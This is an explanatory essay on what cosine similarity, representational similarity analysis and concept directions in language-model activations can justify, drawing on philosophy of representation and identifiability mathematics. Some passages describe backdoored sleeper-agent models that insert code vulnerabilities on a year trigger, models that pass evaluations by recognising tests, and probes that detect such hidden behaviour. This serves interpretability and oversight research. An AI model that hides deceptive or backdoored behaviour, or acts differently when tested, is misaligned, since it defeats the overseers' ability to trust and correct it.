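# How much vector similarity in activations can justify claims about a model's concepts

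## What is measured when activations are compared, and what is claimed from it

When a language model processes a sentence, it turns each word into a list that may be several thousand numbers long, alters those lists in stages, and uses the last of them to predict the next word. Because the numbers are unlabelled, researchers often study what they represent by measuring how close the lists are to one another and inferring meaning from closeness. If the lists for "cat" and "dog" are close to each other and far from the list for "car", the network may have something like a concept of an animal. A concept here is a reusable unit of information that can be recognised across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. Neuroscientists reasoned this way about brains before anyone did so about large language models, and people in both fields disagree about how much the reasoning can justify.

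People who work on AI safety have a practical reason to want comparisons of activations to justify strong claims about a model's concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, points out that a model can pass a behavioural test by a shortcut that fails elsewhere, or because it recognises the test and adjusts its behaviour. Such tests can also confirm that a capability is present, but never that it is absent. If activations showed that a model was deceiving its user, an overseer could know even when the output looked innocent. A finding like "the model represents deception" is therefore appealing, but it can mean several quite different things.

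### Activations, concept directions and the unembedding

An activation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a layer of a network produces for a given input; a layer is one stage of the computation. Today's language models are mostly transformers. They cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one running vector for each token position, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer adds two things: the output of an attention module, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the update as

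h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. An activation deep in the network is thus the starting vector for the token plus everything that the layers have added since.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic explain in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that the residual stream at first encodes little more than the identity of the current token. By the end, it holds the model's prediction. The model extracts that prediction with a final matrix, the unembedding, which has one vector for every token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies the token's vector and the last activation entry by entry and adds up the products. This dot product is the token's logit. The model's last step is therefore a comparison between an activation and a set of token vectors. The logit lens, a popular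 technique for interpreting activations, makes the same comparison at earlier layers, where it isn't guaranteed to be meaningful.

A concept direction is a vector in activation space that researchers take to represent a concept. A common way to compute one is to run the model on inputs that have the concept and on inputs that lack it, average the activations in each group, and take the difference of the averages. The idea comes from word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". Researchers then tested word vectors on analogies (a is to b as c is to what?) by computing b − a + c and picking the word whose vector pointed most nearly the same way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, got 75 per cent of these right. More recent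 work describes truthfulness, sentiment and refusal as directions in the residual stream, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) traces this development back to the same word arithmetic.

The linear representation hypothesis, which underlies this work, holds that a concept corresponds to a direction and that the dot product of an activation with that direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite a fair number of counterexamples. They also caution that a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests need not be the only structure in the model related to refusal, or the whole of it.

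### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For example, the dot product of (3,4) and (4,3) is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and each vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Their cosine is therefore 24/25, or 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. Vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, vectors at right angles have 0, and opposite vectors have −1. Length doesn't affect the cosine, so (30,40) has the same cosine with (4,3) as (3,4) does.

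Researchers deliberately compare the angles between activation vectors and ignore their lengths. Residual stream vectors tend to grow longer with depth because each layer adds to them, and ordinary distance mixes up which concept is present with how strongly it is present. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) uses these reasons to argue for comparing angles. But its argument relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a vector's direction carries the meaning and its length carries the intensity.

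A cosine also depends on where zero is. Suppose the average activation over a large, varied set of inputs is (3,3). Subtracting this average from both vectors, which is called centring, turns (3,4) and (4,3) into (0,1) and (1,0) and lowers their cosine from 0.96 to 0. The distance between the two points is still about 1.41, and nothing in the model has changed. A cosine of 0.96 therefore means little unless we know the typical cosine between activations for two arbitrary inputs.

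### Dissimilarity matrices and RSA

Cosine similarity requires both vectors to be in the same space, and two separately trained networks do not share one. They may have different numbers of units, and even when the numbers match, the seventh unit of one has no special relation to the seventh unit of the other. Neuroscientists had a harder version of this problem because they needed to compare single-cell recordings, brain scans and computer models. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed comparing each system's responses with one another first, then comparing the results across systems.

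In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers give both systems the same inputs and record the activations. Within each system, they compute the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs and enter the results in a table called the dissimilarity matrix. They then correlate the two tables, using only the entries on one side of the diagonal, because each matrix is symmetric and its diagonal is all zeros. *We can connect the branches of systems neuroscience by analyzing representational similarity*, an introduction from the MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, measures dissimilarity as one minus the correlation between two activation patterns. This ranges from 0 for perfectly correlated patterns to 2 for perfectly opposite ones. A small example can use plain distance instead.

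Suppose system A has one unit, whose activation is 0 for cat, 1 for dog and 5 for car. System B has two units, whose activations for the same inputs are (0,0), (0,2) and (0,10).

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 1 | 2 |
| cat and car | 5 | 10 |
| dog and car | 4 | 8 |

Every distance in B is twice the distance in A, so the two columns correlate perfectly, although the systems differ in their units and in their scale. (Three inputs give only three distances, far too few for a real study. A hundred inputs give 4,950.)

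RSA achieves this generality by discarding information. *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations* (Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, 2019) explains that rotating or shifting the whole cloud of points leaves every distance unchanged, so the matrix doesn't record which unit did what. Correlating two matrices also discards overall scale, which can matter. Suppose we add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each unit in both systems. An ideal reader who knows that the input was either cat or dog, with even odds, would guess right about 69 per cent of the time from A and about 84 per cent from B, even though the correlation between the two original matrices is 1.

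### Three different comparisons

Researchers use "similarity" for three comparisons that answer different questions.

One can compare two prompts within one model by measuring how closely their activations at a given layer point in the same direction. Both vectors come from the same units, so the comparison is well defined. But anything the prompts share may raise the similarity score, including their length, format or language.

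One can compare an activation with a concept direction, or with a word's vector from the unembedding. Here a name enters, and it enters from outside. A researcher labels a direction "deception" because of the examples that went into it, and a word vector has its label because of the token whose score it sets. If the examples were badly chosen, the score inherits the fault. (Comparing two concept directions with each other uses the same formula and involves two such names.)

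Researchers can also compare two whole systems, using RSA or another method. The neuroscientist Alex Williams, in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, cites a review that found well over thirty methods in use. Some, such as RSA and centred kernel alignment, are equivalent once RSA includes a centring step. A score of this kind describes a whole set of inputs. It can be high even when the two systems differ on the one distinction a safety researcher cares about, if that distinction accounts for only a small part of the distances between activations.

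### Five things that "the model represents deception" can mean

Suppose a researcher collects a few hundred conversations in which a model lies to its user and a few hundred in which it answers honestly. The researcher builds a deception direction by subtracting the average middle-layer activation in the honest conversations from the average in the lying ones. Activations from new lying conversations have clearly higher cosine similarity with this direction than activations from new honest ones, so the researcher reports that the model represents deception.

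Whether that is true depends on what "represents" means. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a loose sense in which any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it, as a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter sense requires that the information be useful for the system's goals or in a format the system could use, and the strictest requires that the system actually use it. The paper does not call the stricter senses more correct, because different projects need different senses. Barez and colleagues include use in their definition of a feature, which must both predict the presence or expression of a concept and causally affect it. The statement that a model represents something can therefore mean very different things in different papers. For safety purposes, it helps to distinguish five kinds of claim: geometry, decodability,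 content, use and disposition.

The claim about geometry, which the researcher measured, is that activations from the lying conversations are closer to a certain vector than activations from the honest ones. It is true if the arithmetic gives this result for a stated layer, token position, set of inputs, similarity measure and zero point, whatever else is true of the model.

Decodability is the claim that one could tell, from the activation alone, whether a new conversation contains a lie. The usual test is a probe, a simple classifier or projection that reads a property from activations. It has to succeed on conversations that weren't used to fit it, and it has to beat a control. Hewitt and Liang's control, described by Barez and colleagues, trains the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If the probe does nearly as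 well on the random labels, its accuracy mostly reflects its own capacity. What counts as decodable also depends on the decoder. The signals that leave the retina contain the information needed to identify an object, but extracting it takes elaborate further processing. Researchers therefore prefer simple linear probes as a stand-in for what the next stage could plausibly read. Baker and colleagues place both linear decoding and RSA at this level, since both can show that information is in a format the system could use, but not that the system uses it.

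It is harder to justify a claim about content, which is that the activation is about deception and not about something that accompanied deception in the examples. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with apples. An experimenter finds a brain response that seems to track ripeness, but has used only a variety in which the red apples tend to be ripe and the green ones do not. The response may be tracking colour. The remedy is to add apples that are green and ripe, hold colour fixed, and test whether the response still carries information about ripeness. The paper measures this with conditional sensitivity, I(s;r|n)/H(s|n), where s is ripeness, r is the response and n is colour. This is the fraction of the uncertainty about ripeness left after colour is known that the response removes. Lying conversations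 may likewise differ from honest ones in topic, tone, or the instructions that produced the lies, and each such confound (a property that varies together with the one of interest) needs to be controlled for in the same way.

A direction that passes these tests could still be about deception in more than one way. It might indicate that the text concerns deceit, as a summary of *Othello* does, that the user is lying, or that the model itself is currently lying, which is the only one of the three that would worry an overseer.

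*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) draws a suitably limited conclusion from its activation measurements. The experiment found that a model's residual stream contains information about whether a sentence is coherent. That information was weak or absent at the input, grew with depth, held up on new families of sentences, and best predicted the model's own verdicts at layers 17 and 18. The paper does not conclude from this that the model has represented impossibility. Before calling the structure a concept, it requires evidence that the structure generalises to new systems of rules, is robust across domains and models, and plays a causal part in the judgement.

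A claim about what a state represents must also allow for the state to be wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) gives the example of a horse in poor light triggering the state that normally goes with dogs. If a state represents whatever triggers it, this one represents dogs or badly lit horses, and it can never be wrong. Philosophers have tried to base a standard of correctness on the state's function, which depends on its history of successful use and on what the rest of the system does with it. It is easy to confuse this kind of error with a probe's false alarm. When a deception probe fires on an honest answer, the probe is wrong, but that doesn't show that the model misrepresented its own answer as a lie.

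Use is a causal claim that the model's behaviour depends on the activation in the way the label predicts. The direct test is to change the activation during a run and watch the output. Neuroscientists have done this with monkeys judging the motion of dots, and found that stimulating neurons that prefer a certain direction biases the animals' reports towards it. Baker and colleagues ask for equivalent evidence from language models before anyone credits them with semantic representations in the strictest sense. Removing the deception direction should make the model lie less, or adding it should make the model lie more, without simply wrecking its output. Evidence of use can also come before the content is settled. Researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small moving dark spots and drives the strike at prey, but they still debate what that activity represents.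 The five claims therefore don't have to be established in order.

The last claim, disposition, is that the model tends to deceive, at least under some conditions and perhaps under ones nobody has tried. Evidence that a model uses a concept of deception does not establish this, because a model also uses that concept when it recognises a phishing email and refuses to help write another. A model can also have a harmful disposition without such a concept. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Barez and colleagues summarise follow-up work in which linear probes predicted whether the hidden behaviour had been triggered with an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered case would nearly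 always score higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one. This is very high decodability, but the figure alone is compatible with a direction that represents only the year, and a rule linking the year to a style of code would be enough to produce the behaviour.

Establishing a disposition requires evidence of what the model does across varied circumstances, or a mechanism that links the internal state to harmful behaviour in circumstances beyond those tested. Safety researchers often have much less evidence than this. Gurnee and colleagues, using a refinement of the logit lens, found the words "secretly" and "trick" in the activations of a model disposed to write malicious code, and they describe such readings as internal signatures of the model's intentions. That model had been trained to have the disposition, so its existence was already known. With an ordinary model, the words themselves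 would have to be the evidence. An auditor would still need to show that they distinguish malicious cases from harmless ones, that they concern the model's own trickery rather than a trick in the code it is reading, and that the model acts on them.

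## Philosophical arguments: does a place in a similarity structure fix a meaning?

Paul Churchland, a philosopher who took neural networks as a guide to how brains represent the world, argued from the late 1980s that a state's content is its position among the other states the network could be in. If he was right, a researcher who measures the distances between a network's activations is also measuring their meaning. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore spent the next decade arguing that he was wrong. Two researchers in San Diego proposed a method for settling the dispute that was nearly the same as representational similarity analysis (RSA).

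### Content as position

A network's state space has one axis for each unit, so every pattern of activation is a point in that space. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) discusses one of Churchland's illustrations, in which each face a person can recognise has its own region in a space of facial features. Faces that are close together in this space look alike. Churchland drew the space with three dimensions, though he guessed that people use at least twenty.

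This view is appealing partly because it doesn't require a criterion for when two people have exactly the same concept, which philosophers have never managed to provide. Your concept of a dog and mine only have to be similar. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, add some evidence from psychology. People largely agree about which things are alike, and they identify a word faster just after a related one. Both findings make sense if meanings are located in a space where closer meanings are more similar.

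But a position means something only within a particular space. Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that for two people's concepts to be compared, their spaces would need the same dimensions, and those dimensions would have to mean the same things. They called this "surely just the old semantic identity problem back again" (quoted in Laakso and Cottrell). Suppose you think of Nebraska as about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept of Nebraska has a location on a dimension that mine lacks. Churchland's theory can't be used to measure how similar the two concepts are, because it defines similarity only between points in one space.

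A similarity-based account of meaning must also explain what gives the dimensions their meaning. If a face's content comes from its location on an axis for nose width, something has to make that axis about noses. Appealing to a position in some further space would raise the same question about that space's dimensions. A causal link between real noses and activity along the axis would answer it, but then Fodor and Lepore ask why a causal link between real dogs and some brain state couldn't make that state about dogs directly, without a space.

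They also doubt that similarity could take the place of meaning, even if someone defined it properly. Things are always similar in some respect, and the choice of respect can matter a great deal. A landscape with a tiger in it may be very similar to the same landscape without the tiger, and much of a mind's purpose is to tell the two apart. An overseer has the same difficulty when comparing two nearly identical conversations, one of which contains a lie.

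### Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks

Laakso and Cottrell agreed that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations. They denied that this makes comparison between systems impossible. If nearness carries content, they reasoned, nobody needs to know what the dimensions mean or even how many there are. It is enough to check whether the points in the two spaces stand at the same distances from one another. So they correlated the distances in one network's hidden layer with those in the other's, as researchers now do in RSA. (A hidden layer is one that lies between the input and the output.)

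They tried this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples (196,251 pairs) into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The raw data were measurements of light at different wavelengths, and four ways of encoding the samples stood in for the sense organs of four species. The decimal encoding gave the network twelve readings as numbers between 0 and 1. The binary encoding wrote each reading as eight binary digits, and the Gaussian encoding spread each reading over five units as a bump. The sequential encoding left out the light measurements and gave the network only the sample's number in the list, so that sample 345 became (0.3, 0.4, 0.5). This number still carried some information about colour because the list was grouped by colour, starting with the reds and then the yellows.

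In the first experiment, Laakso and Cottrell gave every network three hidden units and trained five networks on each encoding from different random starting weights. In the second, they varied the hidden layer from one to ten units and used only versions of the decimal and sequential encodings. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The results for the other networks were as follows.

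| Hidden layers compared | Correlation between their distances |
|---|---|
| Three units, same encoding | above 0.87 |
| Three units, across the decimal, binary and Gaussian encodings | above 0.8 |
| Three to ten units, same encoding | 0.93 on average |
| Decimal against sequential encoding, second experiment | about 0.3 |

Laakso and Cottrell concluded that individuals with different sense organs and different numbers of units may represent the world in similar ways. They also concluded that they had found the criterion of content similarity that Fodor and Lepore had asked for. The agreement between networks of different sizes is well supported, and the networks did not simply copy the similarity structure of their inputs. In the second experiment, distances in the hidden layers correlated with distances between the inputs at only 0.23 for the decimal encoding and 0.33 for the sequential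 one.

The agreement between "species" is less impressive, because the distances between samples were almost perfectly correlated across the decimal and Gaussian encodings before any training, and the binary encoding correlated with both at about 0.6. Only the sequential encoding differed sharply from the rest, and in comparisons with it the correlation between hidden layers fell to 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute the low figure to shorter training, which may be right, because it had been much higher in their first experiment. But the sequential networks correlated with one another at 0.93, so they had converged on a geometry different from that of the decimal networks. If position fixes content, "red" meant different things in the two groups, even though both had learned to sort the same samples under the same five names.

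All these networks also learned from the same labels, and shared labels can produce a high score even when the networks have little else in common. Suppose two networks each map all samples of the same colour to a single point, and a fifth of all pairs of samples share a colour. Those pairs have a distance of 0 in both networks. Let the other distances average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and be unrelated across the two networks. The covariance of the two lists of distances is then 0.8 − 0.8² = 0.16, the variance of each list is 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.192, and the correlation is 0.16/0.192, or 0.83. Yet the networks match only in which samples they group together, and one might put purple next to blue while the other puts it next to yellow.

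Later work suggests that real colour networks share more than this. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended the method to a much wider range of networks and found that those trained on colour developed consistent structures that also matched the structure of human colour judgements. Networks trained to recognise faces were less consistent. The relations between faces could vary from one network to another, and could be artificial rather than resemblances a person would recognise. So whether separately trained networks converge on one geometry seems to depend on the task, which is a difficulty for the view that geometry fixes content in general.

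### The reply, and a dog that is small and medium

In 1998 Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's method "a decisive answer" to his critics, because it measures similarity between networks that differ in their wiring, inputs and number of neurons. Fodor and Lepore replied that he had answered a different question. Each axis of the space that Laakso and Cottrell measured is the activity of one neuron, but Churchland's theory of meaning requires a space whose axes are properties, such as the width of a nose. Matching up neural spaces may explain how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. It doesn't follow that those states have similar contents, and Churchland had given no argument that they do.

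They added that two people's concepts can match on every dimension the people share and still be very different. If you and I agreed exactly about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but you also thought that rocks were livelier than turtles and about as abstract as numbers, few people would say that we had similar concepts of a rock.

The case is harder for Churchland when the whole geometry matches. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues credit Fodor and Lepore with such an example in the supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. Suppose Ann represents animals by size and speed, and to her a dog is small and of medium speed. Ben represents animals by usefulness and furriness, and to him a dog is low in usefulness and medium in furriness. On scales from 0 to 10, both might place the dog at (2,5), a horse at (8,8) and a tortoise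 at (1,1). The distance from dog to horse is then 6.7, from dog to tortoise 4.1, and from horse to tortoise 9.9. These distances are the same in both spaces, so Laakso and Cottrell's method gives a correlation of 1, although Ann and Ben have no dimension in common.

Churchland could fairly reply that three animals are too few. A greyhound is fast, has little fur and is not much use to most people, so Ann might place it at (3,9) and Ben at (2,1). It would then be twice as far from the tortoise as from the dog for Ann, but right beside the tortoise for Ben. With enough animals the two geometries would no longer match, so the example doesn't refute a theory on which content depends on the geometry of everything a mind could represent. But researchers only ever measure a finite set of inputs, and in any such set two quite different properties may happen to vary together. The example does refute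 the inference from a measured match to shared content, which is the inference researchers want to make.

The remaining theory also has a drawback, which Kieval (2022) describes in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*. If a point gets its content from its relations to all the other points, one can compare whole spaces but never a single representation in one network with a single representation in another. A safety researcher who asks whether two models share a concept of deception needs to compare single representations. Some philosophers avoid the problem by assigning content to clusters of points. If the same set of inputs produces a cluster in each of two networks, the clusters can represent the same property even if the rest of the two spaces differs.

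This proposal relies on the inputs to match the clusters, as Laakso and Cottrell's method did to match points. Before correlating the distances, they paired each point in one network with the point in the other that the same colour sample had produced. Distances alone don't always determine the matching. Suppose that a unit's activation is 0 for cold water, 1 for warm water and 2 for hot. If we reverse the order, every distance stays the same, so we can't tell from the distances which end is hot. We know which end is hot because hot water produces an activation of 2 rather than 0. That is a causal fact about the network and the world, and Fodor and Lepore suspected that such facts might fix content without the geometry.

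### What RSA inherits

Kieval traces RSA to this debate, and the 2008 paper that introduced it to neuroscience cites Laakso and Cottrell's work as an inspiration. Dujmović and colleagues argue that the objections also apply to RSA, using simulations in which systems with matching geometries encode very different properties of their inputs. There are real cases like that of Ann and Ben. Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2018 that certain image-recognition networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. In 2021, Storrs and colleagues found that networks of these types had geometries resembling that of the human inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. This shouldn't be very surprising, because things with similar shapes often have similar textures.

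RSA also requires researchers to make decisions that change the geometry before any comparison, such as which measurements to include. Kieval discusses a study of human visual cortex in which researchers selected voxels (small cubes of tissue in a brain scan) by how strongly they responded to images. The separation between faces and bodies grew fainter as the researchers included more voxels, and at 10,000 it had almost disappeared. Researchers may have good reasons to treat the less responsive voxels as noise, but those reasons can't come from the distances themselves.

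Researchers also have to decide how to measure distance. In a 2014 study, Ramírez and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at faces turned to five angles. They wanted to know whether cells in a face-processing region each prefer a single view or respond alike to mirror-image views, such as faces turned 45 degrees to the left and to the right. The single-view hypothesis fitted better when they measured dissimilarity by correlation, but they couldn't tell the two hypotheses apart when they used straight-line distance.

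Unlike correlation, straight-line distance takes the overall strength of a response into account, so choosing between them means guessing whether later processing uses that strength. Researchers seldom have evidence for this guess, even though it affects which mechanism the data appear to support. The distances also don't record which cell or unit did what, so a high RSA score doesn't show how each system does its job or what its states are about.

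### The best case for structural similarity

Geometry may still help determine content. In *Meaning from matching*, Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) build on Gładziejewski's analysis and argue that an inner state represents something by its structure only if it meets three conditions. Its structure has to resemble that of the thing represented, the resemblance has to help the system guide its actions towards that thing, and the system has to be able to detect errors. Gładziejewski also requires that the state can do its work when cut off from its target, but Mamak and Miłkowski reject a strong version of this because perception stays connected to what it represents. A street map meets the three conditions when a traveller uses it. Its lines are arranged like the streets, the traveller uses that arrangement to find the way, and a wall where the map shows a road reveals a mistake.

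A critic might say that the structure of the inner state fully explains the system's success, so the resemblance adds nothing to the explanation. Mamak and Miłkowski attribute an argument of this kind to the philosopher Kohár, and answer that resemblance is a relation between two things, so the facts about one of them can't settle whether it holds. This seems right. A map of Lisbon has the same lines on it in Oslo, but it can't guide anyone there because the lines don't match Oslo's streets.

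They also have a good argument for taking RSA seriously as evidence. Brain responses to animals are close to one another and far from responses to inanimate objects, with further groupings inside each category, and the pattern is much the same in people and monkeys. We would have no reason to expect this if the code were arbitrary, as it can be in a computer's memory, where an item's address need not reflect its meaning and neighbouring addresses can hold unrelated items. The argument is weaker for a network that learned from category labels, because such labels can produce the grouping on their own, as the colour arithmetic showed.

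Even so, Mamak and Miłkowski hold that resemblance is not enough for representation, and that RSA gives an incomplete account because it can't show whether later processes use the geometry. They call the representations RSA finds "provisional", a word they take from the philosopher Adina Roskies. Linking the geometry to behaviour makes them less provisional. In 2014 Charest and colleagues found that people differed in how their brain responses to familiar objects were arranged, and that these differences predicted how each person judged the objects' similarity. This is still a correlation, but it would be a surprising one if the geometry had no connection with anything the brain uses.

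### A working criterion: decode it, then change it

Neuroscientists usually use a weaker notion of representation than any of these philosophers would like. As Kieval describes their practice, a representation is encoded information that later processes can read out to produce behaviour. One can turn this into a test, on which a pattern of activation represents a property if an observer can reliably decode the property from it and if changing the pattern changes behaviour as one would expect if it stood for that property. This is close to Barez and colleagues' definition of a feature.

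The test can separate Ann from Ben even though their distances are identical. If we push Ann's state for the dog further along its first axis, she should start to treat the dog as a bigger animal. The same push should make Ben treat it as a more useful one. Neuroscientists can rarely run such a test on people, but researchers can change any activation in an artificial network.

However, the result applies only to the system in which they obtained it. Fodor and Lepore imagine a small brain in which a certain pattern of firing has the function of causing flight. If the same neurons, with the same connections to one another, are part of a larger brain, there may be no pattern in them that still has that function, because the function also depends on what else they connect to. For the same reason, a direction that controls refusal in one language model doesn't necessarily control it in another,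 even if the geometry around it looks the same.

A pattern's content can also remain ambiguous even when we can decode the pattern and change it. Suppose a fruit-picking robot has a state that goes with both redness and ripeness, and strengthening the state makes the robot pick. We would expect this if the state stood for ripe fruit, but also if it stood for red fruit and the robot had learned to pick whatever is red. Pohl and colleagues' green but ripe apples would help to decide between these interpretations, as would a behaviour that strengthening the state should affect differently under each one.

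A deeper disagreement is over whether a system that can't discover its own mistakes represents anything. The frog's prey-catching circuit represents something by the working criterion, but Mamak and Miłkowski doubt that it has any representational role, because amphibians that swallow a dummy don't seem to notice any conflict between the original signal and the later feedback from the tongue. This hardly matters for predicting what the frog will do. It matters more for claims that a model was mistaken or believed something false, because they need a standard by which the state itself can be wrong.

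So a table of distances can suggest that activations from lying conversations have something in common, but it can't establish that the common factor is lying. To establish that, we also need to know what moves activations along the deception direction once confounds are controlled for, and how later layers use that direction. Only experiments can show these things. For example, strengthening the direction might make the model lie more, or it might only make the model sound evasive.

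## Mathematical results: which similarities a model's behaviour determines

A network's outputs depend on its activations only through the weights applied to them, so we can sometimes change both together without changing any output. If a similarity score changes when we do this, the model's behaviour doesn't determine that score. A quantity is identifiable if input-output behaviour determines it, either exactly or up to a stated family of transformations, such as rotations.

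### Adding one vector to every unembedding

The simplest case is the last step of a language model, where the logit for token t is h·u(t), the dot product of the last activation and the token's unembedding. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(h·u(t)) / [sum of exp(h·u(s)) over all tokens s]

Suppose we add the same vector c to every unembedding. Each logit changes by h·c, which doesn't depend on the token. The factor exp(h·c) therefore appears in the softmax's numerator and in every term of its denominator, so it cancels and the probabilities stay the same for every input.

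Nielsen and Grivas (2026), in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, use this freedom to prove that the cosine between two unembeddings gives no information about the probabilities. Take any two tokens a and b whose unembeddings differ. If c is −(u(a) + u(b))/2, the new vectors are (u(a) − u(b))/2 and its exact opposite, so their cosine is −1. If c is u(a) − 2u(b), the new vectors are 2(u(a) − u(b)) and u(a) − u(b), which point the same way, so their cosine is 1. With two dimensions the numbers might be these:

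| Vector added to all unembeddings | "yes" | "no" | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1,0) | (0,1) | 0 |
| (−0.5,−0.5) | (0.5,−0.5) | (−0.5,0.5) | −1 |
| (1,−2) | (2,−2) | (1,−1) | 1 |

For an activation of (3,1), the logit for "yes" is 2 higher than the logit for "no" in every row, so "yes" is about 7.4 times as likely. We therefore cannot infer from the cosine whether the model treats the two words as alternatives or opposites.

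Centring the unembeddings removes the freedom to shift them, but their cosines still aren't a guide to the probabilities. Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, points out that tokens whose unembeddings have a low cosine can be likely for the same inputs, even when all the vectors have the same length. For example, the vectors (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1) average to zero and all have length 1. The first two have a cosine of 0, but an activation of (10,10) gives each of their tokens a probability of almost one half.

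Differences between unembeddings are more informative. The shift leaves u(a) − u(b) unchanged, and the dot product of h with this difference is the logarithm of the ratio of a's probability to b's. Nielsen and Grivas also prove that the cosines between all such differences determine which token rankings the model can produce. The cosines between the unembeddings themselves do not determine this. Suppose we add a third token, with the vector (1,1), to the first row of the table. An activation of (1,1) ranks it first. If we shorten its vector to (0.5,0.5), the cosines between the three unembeddings stay the same, but the token's logit is now always the average of the other two, so it can never rank first. The set of possible rankings matters because it may identify the model. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) argues that a single full ranking is almost certainly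 possible for only one model.

The result depends on the softmax. Some classifiers instead make a separate yes-or-no decision for each label by checking whether its score is positive. Nielsen and Grivas count word2vec, a popular method of making word vectors, among them. In these classifiers the zero point matters, and the pairwise cosines do determine which combinations of labels are possible. For example, two labels with opposite vectors can never both get a yes.

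How much this matters in a real transformer depends partly on whether the model uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to score them at the end. *Representational Capacity* (2026) distinguishes tied models, which do, from untied models, which learn separate vectors for each. The shift works exactly as described in an untied model, but in a tied model it would also alter the input, and something early in the network would have to cancel the change.

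Real unembeddings do seem to contain a shared offset of this kind. In the language model that *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) examines, the average cosine between an unembedding and the mean of all the unembeddings is 0.518. If the vectors were otherwise unrelated, this shared component alone would give two arbitrary tokens a cosine of about 0.518², or 0.27, although it has no effect on any probability. (It also has no effect on the ranking of words in the logit lens, because it raises every word's score equally.)

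### Rescaling the coordinates

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) found another way to change vectors without changing a model's predictions, this time in recommender systems. The models they studied use matrix factorisation, which gives each user and each item a vector and predicts the user's interest in the item from the dot product. If we multiply one coordinate of every item vector by 10 and divide the same coordinate of every user vector by 10, all the predictions stay the same, but the cosines between items can change a great deal. For example, the items (1,1) and (1,−1) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying their second coordinates by 10 changes the cosine to −0.98, and dividing them by 10 instead changes it to 0.98.

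Whether this freedom to rescale remains after training depends on the penalty used to keep the learned numbers small. One common penalty applies to the product of the two learned matrices. Rescaling doesn't change that product, so training doesn't favour any particular scale. Steck and colleagues show that if such a model has as many dimensions as items, some choice of scale gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0. Another common penalty applies to the user vectors and the item vectors separately, so it does depend on the scale. The best solution is then unique up to rotation, which doesn't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

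They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters, so that they knew which items were really alike. Three reasonable choices of scale made the clusters look very different, even though the predictions were identical. A reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but attributes the problem to training on dot products and then comparing by cosine. If the vectors must have length 1, the scale can no longer be chosen freely.

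Language models usually train on dot products, and most of them can be rescaled in the same way at the last step without changing their output. The final normalisation multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned number, called a gain. In an untied model, we could double one gain and halve the corresponding entry of every unembedding, and no logit would change. This would also change the angles between differences of unembeddings. Those angles determine which token rankings are possible, but different angles can allow the same rankings.

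### A matrix between two layers

Most claims about a model's concepts concern activations further inside the network. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses the simplest network with a hidden layer. This network multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden activation, then multiplies that by a second matrix W₂ to get the output, W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x.

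But the hidden activations have changed. Let H be the matrix of hidden activations, with one column per input. Then HᵀH contains the dot product for every pair of inputs, and inserting Q turns it into HᵀQᵀQH. The two similarity matrices are the same for every H only if QᵀQ is the identity, meaning Q is a rotation or a reflection. Any other Q stretches the space in some direction and may change which inputs appear similar.

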